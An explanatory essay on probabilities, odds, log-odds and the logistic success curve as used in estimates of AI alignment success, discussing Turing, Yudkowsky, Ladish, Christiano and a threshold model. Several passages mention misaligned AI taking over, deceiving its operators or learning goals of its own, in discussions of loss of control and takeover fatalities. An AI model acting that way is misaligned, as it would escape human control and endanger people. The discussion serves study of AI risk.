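# Logistic curves and log-odds in estimates of AI alignment success

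## Probabilities, odds and the logistic curve

AI alignment is the task of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, including systems that are far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody knows how hard the task is, but many people who work on it still estimate the probability that it will succeed, or the probability of the catastrophe they fear if it fails, which is nicknamed P(doom). One reason to estimate these probabilities is that so many lives are at stake that even a small change matters. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

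These estimates are rough. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, put the risk at 10% to 20% in 2026 and said in the same interview that anybody who estimates it is making a wild guess. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks whether trading these estimates is a good way to start a conversation about the risk.

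People who put probabilities on AI alignment success often reason in log-odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up. They picture the chance of success as an S-shaped logistic curve, which converts log-odds back into a probability. The arithmetic is short but easy to apply to the wrong event, so this section covers the events first.

### Success, takeover and extinction

"Alignment succeeds", "AI does not take over" and "humanity does not go extinct" are three different claims. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his definitions on two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs acting against their users' and designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do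 for people. Humanity fails on alignment if it fails on Safety, but it solves alignment only if it achieves both goals, builds superintelligent agents, and learns to draw out their useful abilities safely.

Many outcomes involve neither a solution to alignment nor an AI takeover. In Carlsmith's terms, a world that never builds such agents has avoided the problem, and a world that builds them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics research has handled it.

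Takeover and extinction also have different probabilities. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have a roughly 25% chance of causing human extinction and would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now alive. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but the distinction doesn't depend on the 25% being right.

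Take an imaginary forecaster who gives 20% to solving alignment, 25% to avoiding or handling it, and 55% to a loss of control. With Greenblatt's 25%, her probability of extinction through an AI takeover is 0.55 × 0.25, or about 14%. Asked for her P(doom), she could honestly answer 14% or 55%. Somebody who knew only her chance of success, and subtracted it from one, would report 80%. (Her three outcomes exclude one another because the example says so. Carlsmith allows for a messier case, in which one developer solves the problem too late to stop somebody else's rogue AI.)

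Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The wording of a survey question affects the answers somewhat. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions: AI advances causing this at any time, AI advances causing it within 100 years, or a human inability to control future AI causing it. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

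Estimates vary more with who answers. The researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the version without a time limit. The median answer to an adapted version at a public event at Harvard was in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience's self-selection, but also lists a qualification added to the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

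Harford recounts how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, would fix vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline, and waiting. Waiting is of little use when the prediction is human extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm it, but the prediction can still have a clear measure and a deadline. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave both in 2026 when he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

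### From probability to log-odds and back

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or odds of 1:4. The log-odds, which statisticians also call the logit, are the logarithm of that ratio:

x = ln( p / (1 − p) )

They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. To go back, raise e to both sides, which gives e^x = p / (1 − p), and solve for p. The result is the logistic function:

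p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic curve is S-shaped. As x increases, it stays almost flat just above 0, rises steeply through 0.5 and then flattens again just below 1.

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. In base 2 the unit is the bit, which is one doubling of the odds, and the logistic function for b bits becomes 1 / (1 + 2^(−b)). Powers of two make the conversion easy by hand. A probability of 20% gives odds of 1/4, or 2^(−2), so the log-odds are −2 bits (−1.386 with natural logarithms). Converting −2 bits back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + 2^2) = 1/5, or 20%.

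Swapping an event for its opposite flips the sign of its log-odds. An 80% chance of failure is +2 bits, so a 20% chance of success is −2 bits. This is convenient, but it misleads anyone who treats doom and success as opposites, which they are not. The imaginary forecaster's 14% for extinction is about −2.65 bits. Flipping the sign gives +2.65 bits, or an 86% chance of avoiding extinction, but her log-odds of solving alignment are −2 bits, or 20%.

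One extra bit does very different things to a probability depending on where it starts:

| Starting probability | Odds | Log-odds in bits | Probability after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1:9 | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9:1 | +3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99:1 | +6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

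In the table, each bit of evidence in favor raises a probability p to 2p / (1 + p). Five bits take 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, uses this sequence to show how probabilities bunch up near the end of their range while the log-odds increase in equal steps. Probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to log-odds of minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can change the mind of a person who assigns exactly 0 or 1.

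The log-odds scale is useful mainly because it stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 11% to 10% and going from 1% to one in a million are both falls of about one percentage point, but Arbital calculates the first as a change of 0.15 bits and the second as about 13.3 bits. The same happens near 100%. Scribner quotes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's P(doom) of 99.99%, which is less than one percentage point above 99%. In log-odds, 99.99% is 13.3 bits and 99% is 6.6, so a person at 99% would need evidence worth about 6.7 bits, a hundredfold change in the odds, to reach his estimate.

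One bit doubles the odds, but it roughly doubles the probability only when the probability is small, because then 1 − p is close to 1 and odds and probability are nearly equal. In general, doubling a probability p takes 1 + log₂((1 − p) / (1 − 2p)) bits. That is 1.01 bits from 1% to 2%, 1.17 from 10% to 20% (the two ends of Hinton's range), and 2.58 from 40% to 80%. A probability above 50% cannot double. When the probability is close to 1, one more bit roughly halves the chance that the event does not happen, as the last row of the table shows.

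### Adding up evidence

Bits earn their keep through Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence should change a probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule in its odds form is:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction at the end is the Bayes factor. The rule comes from dividing Bayes' theorem for H by Bayes' theorem for its negation, which cancels the overall probability of the evidence. The factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Someone who gives H a probability of 20% and then sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 moves from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, which is 50%. Multiplying the probability by 4 would have given 80%, and multiplying it by 10 would have given an impossible 200%.

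Alan Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper he wrote during the Second World War and that stayed secret for decades, teaches the rule with a dead man. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1:4. (Turing made up his statistics and admits as much.) Three facts are known about the man:

- He died in his bed, as do 2/3 of those who die of heart failure and 1/4 of the others, a factor of 8/3.
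- His father died of heart failure, which holds for 2/5 of the one group and 1/6 of the other, a factor of 2.4.
- His bedroom was on the ground floor, which holds for 1/2 and 1/20, a factor of 10.

The product of the factors is 64. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/4 by 64 gives 16, so the odds are 16:1 that his heart killed him, a probability of 94%.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is all people mean when they say that evidence adds in log-odds. In bits, the starting point is −2, the three facts add 1.42, 1.26 and 3.32, and the total is +4.

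Evidence can be added only if the pieces are independent in the sense Turing spells out. Among men who died of heart failure, knowing that a man slept on the ground floor must not make it more likely that he died in bed, and the same must hold among men who died of something else. Real facts are seldom independent in this way. A man too ill to climb the stairs might well sleep on the ground floor and also die in bed, whatever his illness. If sleeping on the ground floor added no evidence beyond the other two facts, the combined factor would drop from 64 to 6.4 and the probability from 94% to 62%. Someone who adds up five arguments for optimism about AI that all rest on the same observation makes the same mistake, because they count that observation five times.

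Turing measured evidence in decibans, and I. J. Good was his main statistical assistant in 1941. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) explains the unit's name. Printers in the town of Banbury produced tens of thousands of sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores for a secret process, Banburismus. Turing named a factor of ten a ban in honour of the town, and a tenth of that, on the logarithmic scale, a deciban. One bit is about three decibans. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can detect. A full deciban moves a probability of 50% to about 56%. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the logarithm of a Bayes factor in 1878 under the name "weight of evidence", but Turing did not know this.

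The codebreakers could have much stronger evidence than anyone has when estimating the success of alignment. Turing imagines three messages in a new kind of traffic, each with the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places, and asks whether a rule of the cipher put them there. For the starting probability he multiplies 1/500, "a complete guess", by 1/15, another guess, and by 1/676 for that particular pair of letters, and gets about one in five million, or −22.3 bits. If the letters were random, the probability that all three messages would show that pair is only 1/676³, so the evidence provides 28.2 bits and brings the odds to about 60:1 in favour of the rule. The evidence is so strong that the odds would still be about 6:1 if the 1/500 guess were ten times too high. Nobody has 28 bits of such clean evidence about the future of AI, so an estimate of alignment success still depends heavily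 on the starting guess.

Turing calls his own argument "to some extent fallacious", because it considers only two possibilities, a fixed rule and pure chance. The pair might instead change from day to day, or stand for some common pair of letters in a simple substitution cipher. The denominator of a Bayes factor has to cover every way the hypothesis could be false, including ways nobody has thought of yet, and there are many of these for a question like "will alignment succeed?"

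### Evidence and action

A shift of one bit can describe a change in someone's beliefs about the world or a change in the world itself. Suppose a researcher who gives alignment a 20% chance of success reads about an experiment whose result was twice as likely when alignment will succeed as when it will fail. Her estimate rises to 33%, but only her beliefs have changed. If she instead invents a better training method that raises the chance of success from 20% to 33%, the shift is the same size, but it comes from a change in the world.

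The difference between gathering evidence and taking action matters for planning. Nobody can expect, on average, to become more hopeful by looking at evidence. Suppose an AI system will pass some test with a probability of 80% if alignment is going to succeed and 40% if it is not. Starting from an estimate of 20%, a pass is 48% likely and raises the estimate to 33%, while a failure is 52% likely and lowers it to 7.7%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 20%. Running the test improves the odds of success only if somebody acts differently because of the result, whereas an action can have a positive expected effect directly.

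Under Bayes' rule, evidence with a factor of 2 is worth one bit to everyone, whether they started at 1% or at 99%. No equivalent theorem exists for actions. The idea that a year of good research adds the same number of bits whatever the current chance of success is an empirical claim, and it could be false. For example, a safety measure that averted one in five of the failures that would otherwise happen would raise a 90% chance of success to 92%, a gain of 0.35 bits. It would raise a 20% chance to 36%, a gain of 1.17 bits, and a 1% chance to 20.8%, a gain of 4.7 bits. An optimist at 90% and a pessimist at 1% who agreed completely about what the measure does would therefore disagree by a factor of 13 about how many bits it is worth.

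The expected number of lives saved is proportional to the reduction in the probability of extinction. Gowers's figure of eight million is 0.1 percentage points multiplied by the world's population, whatever the initial risk. The change in log-odds, however, depends on where the risk starts. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49.9% changes the log-odds by about 0.006 bits, while cutting it from 1% to 0.9% changes them by 0.15 bits, more than 25 times as much, for the same number of expected lives.

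## Yudkowsky's logistic success curve for alignment

The phrase "logistic success curve," as applied to AI alignment, comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017. The dialogue is about a careless software project. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to study how to make advanced AI behave as intended.

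One character, Amber, has invested in a company that has raised a hundred million dollars to build "merchant drones", which would fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling things and using machine learning to work out prices. Mr Topaz, who heads the company, does not think anybody will fool the drones into giving money away, and the staff plan to start on security once they have a working prototype. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, for a few tips to pass on. Coral thinks the project can't be saved, but Amber pleads that raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable.

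Coral answers that success often follows a logistic curve, on which people should measure distances in multiplicative odds, not percentage points. The project's odds might start at 1,000,000:1 against. Some very tactful advice might quintuple Topaz's chances, to 200,000:1 against, but both chances round to 0.0%. A project whose fundamentals gave it a 15% chance would be on a better part of the curve, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

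### Working Coral's numbers

Odds of 1,000,000:1 against are −19.9 bits. Multiplying the odds by five adds log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and leaves the chance of success at 0.0005%. Reaching even odds takes 8.6 such steps, so nine in practice:

| Quintuplings so far | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1:200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 1:8,000 | 0.0125% |
| 5 | 1:320 | 0.31% |
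| 7 | 1:12.8 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 1:2.56 | 28% |
| 9 | 1.95:1 | 66% |

The first step adds 0.0004 percentage points and the ninth adds 38. Someone who rounded to whole percentages would see no progress in the first five steps, although in log-odds they cover more than half the distance to a 50% chance.

Raising the probability of success from 15% to 30% takes 1.3 bits, and raising it from 15% to 80% takes 4.5. The same 4.5 bits would still leave the drone project with odds of about 44,000:1 against. The gain of ten percentage points that Amber hopes for would take 16.8 bits from Topaz's starting point, compared with 0.9 bits from 15%.

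Coral speaks of quintupling Topaz's "chances" and quintupling the odds as if they were the same. This makes almost no difference at one in a million, but at 15%, quintupling the odds gives a 47% chance, while quintupling the chance gives 75%.

The curve's steepness is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, about 0.13 at 15%, and one millionth at the drone project's starting odds. A small gain in log-odds therefore raises the probability about half as much at 15% as at 50%, but over 100,000 times as much as it does for the drone project.

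### Where the million comes from

This arithmetic assumes the starting odds and can't establish whether Topaz really faces odds of a million to one. Coral thinks Topaz's odds are terrible for reasons unrelated to logistic functions.

Coral has not met Topaz and is relying on Amber's account of him. The drones are a new kind of system, so the company has no established security practices to copy. Topaz imagines how his product will work but not how it might fail. People with a talent for security are rare, and people without it have trouble recognising it in others, so Topaz would struggle to hire the right advisor. Security would also add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less, and Topaz is worried about competitors.

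These are decent reasons to bet against the company, but they don't justify odds of a million to one, a figure Coral offers only as the sort of number involved. At 100:1 against, the same tactful advice would raise the chance of success from 1% to 4.8%, which would be well worth a few awkward meetings for a hundred-million-dollar company.

A remark later in the dialogue suggests why progress might multiply the chance of success when that chance is low, though Coral doesn't derive the logistic shape either. Coral insists that everything an attacker can reach must be robust, along with everything those parts interact with. Suppose the drones have twenty such parts, each with an independent 50% chance of being secure, and one insecure part compromises the whole system. The chance that all twenty are secure is 1 in 1,048,576, almost exactly Coral's figure. Making one part certain to be secure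 doubles that chance, a gain of one bit.

This model agrees with Coral's rule only while the chance of success is small. When only one doubtful part remains, securing it raises the project's chance of success from 50% to 100%, which is an infinite increase in log-odds.

The twenty parts are unlikely to be independent, since the same man's indifference weakens all of them. A leader who raised each part from 50% to 90% would lift the company's chance from one in a million to 12%, a gain of 17 bits, so a large change can be possible even when small improvements are hopeless. Coral's only constructive suggestion is along these lines, to try to start another drone project run by somebody security experts would vouch for.

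### "Death with dignity"

In a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity's chance of survival and announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the opening, in which Yudkowsky calls it obvious that humanity won't solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", and calls survival unattainable. He placed Earth's prospects at the bottom of the logistic success curve, where doubling the chance of survival only takes it from 0% to 0%.

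People find it hard to stay motivated by a change from 0% to 0%, so Yudkowsky proposed another goal, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined the unit of dignity as log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns humanity one bit of dignity, even if the chance rounds to 0% before and after. (The commenters soon disagreed about how anybody would measure such bits, and about whether log-odds make a coherent goal at all.)

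"From 0% to 0%" could describe doubling any chance below 0.25%, or −8.6 bits, because the result would still round to 0%. From 0.1%, a figure that Yudkowsky mentions as an improvement on zero, humanity would have to double its odds about ten times to reach even odds, and from one in a million, about twenty times. Doubling a 0.1% chance of survival adds 0.1 percentage points, the same change that Gowers valued at over eight million expected lives, while doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds about 8,000 expected lives.

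Yudkowsky said that enough people could in principle contribute enough bits for humanity to survive, but he expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each, and further bad news to make things worse. Starting from a 0.1% chance of survival, three bits would raise it to 0.8%.

Yudkowsky also described his own effort in terms of the curve's slope. He had fought hardest, and to some degree burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and by 2022 he was trying a little less hard. This makes sense if the same effort adds the same number of bits at both times, since one bit raises the probability by 17 percentage points from 50% but by only 0.1 points from 0.1%.

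### The argument for starting at the bottom

Yudkowsky's case for such a low starting point rests mostly on his judgements about particular people and organisations. MIRI had not solved alignment. He thought the complicated schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had no chance of working before Google's AI lab DeepMind destroyed the world. He thought Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks would at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He expected managers to ask what to do, hear that nobody knew, and carry on because rival labs were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

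This story can be read as a series of four steps. The warning has to be convincing, the managers have to act on it, somebody has to find a remedy, and the rivals have to hold off long enough. If humanity had an 18% chance of completing each step, given that it had completed the earlier ones, its chance of completing all four would be 0.1%. At 50% each, the chance would be 6%. These estimates are six bits apart, and choosing between them depends on how one expects managers and researchers to behave. The calculation also leaves out every other way humanity might survive, each of which would add to its total chance of survival.

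Yudkowsky also lowered his estimates sharply because the engineering is hard. He thought a scheme that looked sure to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that looked 40% likely to work had a 0% chance. Lowering 40% to a figure that rounds to 0% means reducing the odds by a factor of more than 130, or at least seven bits. His reasons were that nobody has built such an AI before, that the target is small, that engineers cannot fully test the system before they face the real danger, and that surprises in rocketry and computer security seldom make the work easier.

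Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also relies on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Kraus objects that historical analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent, and that people could use AI systems to speed up alignment research. He treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question. The analogies are a fair reason for some discount, but its size is hard to estimate from them. A discount of two bits would reduce the 40% scheme's chance of working to 14%.

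The logistic function accepts any starting value, so it does not determine where humanity starts on the curve. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, later used the same curve to say that humanity is not stuck at the bottom.

### How much of it was a joke

The post was published on April Fool's Day, which caused some confusion. Most of it consists of questions and answers, and the last question is whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky's answer begins "Why, of course!" After checking with him and Soares, a MIRI colleague later explained that this answer and the title were the jokes. The colleague said that MIRI had not adopted a strategy of dying with dignity and that the "0%" was imprecise, but that the pessimism was sincere.

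The colleague also denied that everyone at MIRI shared it. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of these estimates lie on the steep part of the curve, though five answers is a very small sample. One more bit would raise the most hopeful estimate of success from 34% to 51%, and the least hopeful from 2% to 4%.

In 2014, Soares himself reportedly gave a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He raised his estimate to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him, then lowered it when the politics soured and he decided that some of the attendees were less capable than he had thought. The increase amounted to at least 1.1 bits of log-odds, and he based it largely on his impression of the people there.

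### Ladish's reply

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish assumes for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log-odds of survival. He doubts that thinking of the work as "dying with dignity" helps anyone achieve that aim. The phrase reminds him of terminally ill patients who have accepted death, and he finds it demotivating.

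Ladish's alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage. It is better to look for "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and play as though one of them will turn up. Ladish says that his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the connotations differ, so the disagreement is about psychology. He allows that Yudkowsky's framing may suit some people.

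A card player with two winning cards left in a deck of forty knows that the next draw has a 5% chance of producing one, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways alignment could succeed. Ladish accepts that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them. He suggests searching for alignment methods that might work, for exceptionally talented researchers, and for policies that would allow more time.

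Yudkowsky had warned in the post against assuming some convenient fact and planning as if it were true, and Ladish concedes that his own framing carries this risk. He answers that any workable plan probably needs several things to go right, and that a person may reasonably work on one of them while thinking the others unlikely. If a plan needs three independent things, each with a 10% chance, it has a 0.1% chance of success. Raising one of the three to 20% doubles the plan's chance, a gain of one bit. A person who assumed that the other two would work out would value the same effort at ten percentage points instead of 0.1, overestimating it a hundredfold.

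### Yudkowsky and MIRI in 2025 and 2026

Kraus judges that Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable since 2022. He reports that Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a figure Kraus considers premature. That figure gives Roose survival odds of 1:199, or −7.6 bits, which is about twelve bits better than the odds Coral gave Topaz.

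MIRI's work has changed more than its outlook. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research, but since then it has focused on warning the public and seeking an international halt to the race for superintelligence. MIRI (2025) told donors that the default outcome is lethal "but the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Its June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), asked readers to press their political representatives for a halt.

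The hope and the pessimism are compatible because the hope is about never building a superintelligence, and the pessimism is about surviving one. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is likewise conditional on someone building it. Suppose someone gives humanity a 0.5% chance of surviving a superintelligence and a 10% chance of never building one. The overall chance of survival is then 10.45%. Doubling the odds of surviving a superintelligence raises it to 10.9%, while doubling the chance of a lasting halt raises it to 20.4%. On these invented numbers, a person who despairs of alignment research has good reason to lobby for a treaty, much as Coral told Amber to look for another project. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would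 be a sad consolation prize, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that in October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left at more than 50%, though he does not think this outcome is inevitable. His figure covers both whether anyone builds a superintelligence in that time and what happens if they do. Someone who was 99% sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and who gave a 55% chance that one would arrive soon enough for that to happen within the decade, would answer about 54%. That answer is close to even odds, where the logistic curve is steepest.

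## Measuring alignment progress in bits when people disagree about the odds

Paul Christiano, whose alignment schemes the "death with dignity" post had dismissed, replied in the comments that he disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its words, but liked the idea of valuing work by the log-odds it adds. He thought it would help people with very different views of the danger talk to each other. He expected them to agree much more easily that a piece of research is worth one bit than that it halves the risk of doom.

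If he is right, two people who disagree about whether humanity will survive could still agree on how many bits of progress each research result is worth.

### One breakthrough, two estimates

The LessWrong user Raemon was surprised by this and asked what log-odds added to other ways of stating probabilities. Christiano answered with an example in which Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%. Researchers then solve ontology identification, the problem of making sense of what an AI system knows when it represents the world in a way alien to people. The solution looks practical and suggests how to attack other hard problems. Christiano imagined that such a "smashing success" might lower his own estimate from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

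Christiano's odds of doom fall from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 bits. Yudkowsky's fall from 99:1 to 49:1, a factor of 2.02, or 1.01 bits. Other measures of the same change leave the two men far apart (the example treats doom and success as opposites, so a 20% risk is an 80% chance of success):

| Measure of the improvement | Risk falls from 20% to 10% | Risk falls from 99% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
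| Percentage points | 10 | 1 |
| Doublings of the chance of success | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Halvings of the risk | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| Bits of log-odds | 1.17 | 1.01 |

The last row is the sum of the two rows above it, because the odds of success are the chance of success divided by the risk. The optimist's bit comes almost entirely from halving the risk, and the pessimist's from doubling the chance of success.

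Christiano concluded that people argue about two separate issues: how much a result helps and how doomed humanity is anyway. He thought bits mostly capture how much a result helps, and that the real disagreement is about how doomed humanity is.

He had separated similar quantities in an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. There he says that the value of the work depends on the fraction of the expected future lost by messing up alignment, multiplied by how strongly that fraction responds to effort. He guessed that the fraction was about 10%. One bit of progress cuts a 20% risk by 8.9 percentage points but a 99% risk by just under 1. The optimist and the pessimist in the example could therefore agree that a project provides one bit of progress, while their estimates of the expected number of lives saved differ by a factor of nine.

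Christiano chose the four probabilities himself, so the example shows what agreement would look like but gives little reason to expect it. The figures also imply, oddly, that the breakthrough averts half of the failures the optimist expected but only about one in a hundred of those the pessimist expected. Why would the same discovery do so much less in the pessimist's world?

### The lock and the swimmers

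One commenter compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark, where nobody can see how many dials it has. Suppose people learn that the first digit is 3. If each dial has ten digits, a random guess at the rest is ten times as likely to open the lock as a random guess was before, a gain of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials believes 6.64 bits remain, and someone who thinks it has ten believes 29.90 remain, but both can agree that they have gained 3.32 bits.

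These are bits of log-probability, the "doublings of the chance of success" in the table. They match bits of log-odds only while success is very unlikely. On a three-dial lock, finding the second digit raises the chance of opening it from 1% to 10%, which adds 3.32 bits of log-probability but 3.46 bits of log-odds. Finding the third digit raises the chance to 100%, which adds another 3.32 bits of log-probability but infinite log-odds. Securing the last doubtful part of the merchant drones also adds infinite log-odds.

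An optimist who gives alignment an 80% chance of success has only 0.32 bits left to gain on the log-probability scale, so no discovery could be worth 3.32 bits to her. The lock example shows how two pessimists, one who puts the chance at a thousandth and one at a ten-billionth, could agree about progress, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's pair.

The same commenter suggested that optimists and pessimists could both count reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of the solution. This technique trains a model on people's judgements of its output, so nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour by hand. A pessimist might accept that it is progress and still expect the finished system to kill everyone, for instance because it learned goals of its own in training. But nobody can list what alignment requires in the way that anyone can list the dials that must be set to open a combination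 lock, so a pessimist could also reasonably doubt that human feedback is one of the requirements.

Another commenter offered a version without logarithms. A plane has crashed in the ocean and the survivors must swim west to reach land. The optimist thinks the shore is just over the horizon, and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away. They can still agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west.

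The survivors agree on what to do because the rule is that they must swim. Without that rule, someone who thought the shore was a thousand miles away would do better to stay by the wreckage and hope for a ship. MIRI's change from technical research to campaigning for a halt resembles this choice. The survivors' agreement about distance is better founded, but miles are not log-odds, because how much a mile improves someone's odds of survival depends on how far people can swim and how much that varies.

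### The threshold model

Thomas Kwa, also in the comments, explained how distance relates to log-odds. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold, and that quality depends partly on luck. If quality follows a logistic distribution and research raises the middle value of that distribution, each unit of increase in that middle value adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, wherever the threshold is.

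The derivation takes a few lines. Write the quality of the effort as

Q = m + s·e

where m is its expected value, e is luck, and s sets how much luck matters. Luck follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, for which the probability that e is greater than some number z is 1 / (1 + e^z). (The e in e^z is the usual mathematical constant.) Success means that Q is greater than the threshold T, which happens when luck is greater than (T − m)/s. So

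P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^((T − m)/s))

This is the logistic function of (m − T)/s, so the log-odds of success are (m − T)/s. Raising m by d adds d/s to the log-odds, whatever the value of T.

If s = 1, research that raises expected quality by d = 0.7 raises the log-odds of success by 1.01 bits. Someone who thinks the threshold is 2 units above the expected quality sees the chance of success rise from 11.9% to 21.4%. Someone who thinks it is 6 units above sees a rise from 0.25% to 0.50%. Their estimates of the gain differ by a factor of about forty in percentage points but are the same in bits.

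The model also explains why Christiano's breakthrough averts so few of the pessimist's failures. With s = 1, a 20% risk means that expected quality is 1.39 units above the threshold, so failure takes bad luck, and many failures fall only slightly short. A 99% risk means that expected quality is 4.6 units below the threshold, and most failures fall too far short for one breakthrough to prevent them. An improvement of 0.81 units cuts the optimist's risk from 20% to 10% but the pessimist's only from 99% to 97.8%, close to the 98% that Christiano guessed.

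### What the two people must already share

Two people will calculate the same number of bits for the same progress only if they assume the same s. We can work out only the ratio (m − T)/s from a person's probability of success. A pessimist at 1% might think that the work is 4.6 units short and luck has a spread of 1, or that it is 9.2 units short and luck has a spread of 2. The 0.7-unit step is one bit with the smaller spread but only half a bit with the larger. Nobody has measured s, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because humanity may get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence.

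They must also agree about d, the amount by which the research improves the effort. Christiano's own writing gives some reason to doubt his claim that the real disagreement lies elsewhere. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published later in 2022, he calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He also thinks that when a technique doesn't immediately solve a problem, Yudkowsky tends to conclude that research on it won't help much. Measuring in bits would not remove this disagreement about how much research helps.

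The derivation assumes that each person is certain of T, although the two people may believe different values. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", because society has put very little effort into it. Suppose somebody thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 2 units below the expected quality, which would make alignment fairly easy, or 6 units above it. Her chance of success is the average of 88.1% and 0.25%, or 44.2%. The 0.7-unit step raises the two figures to 93.7% and 0.50%, and their average to 47.1%. That is a gain of only 0.17 bits, although the step would be worth 1.01 bits if she knew the threshold, whichever of the two it was.

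Her overall odds barely move because they depend mainly on whether the problem is easy or hard, which the research doesn't change. One could include her doubt about T in s, giving the outcome a wider spread for her. But then two people with different amounts of doubt would have different values of s, so they would no longer agree on the bits. Christiano gets much of his hope from worlds where alignment turns out to be easier, even though his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong. Research aimed at the hard cases might be worth far fewer bits to someone with his hopes than to someone who thinks only the hard cases are possible.

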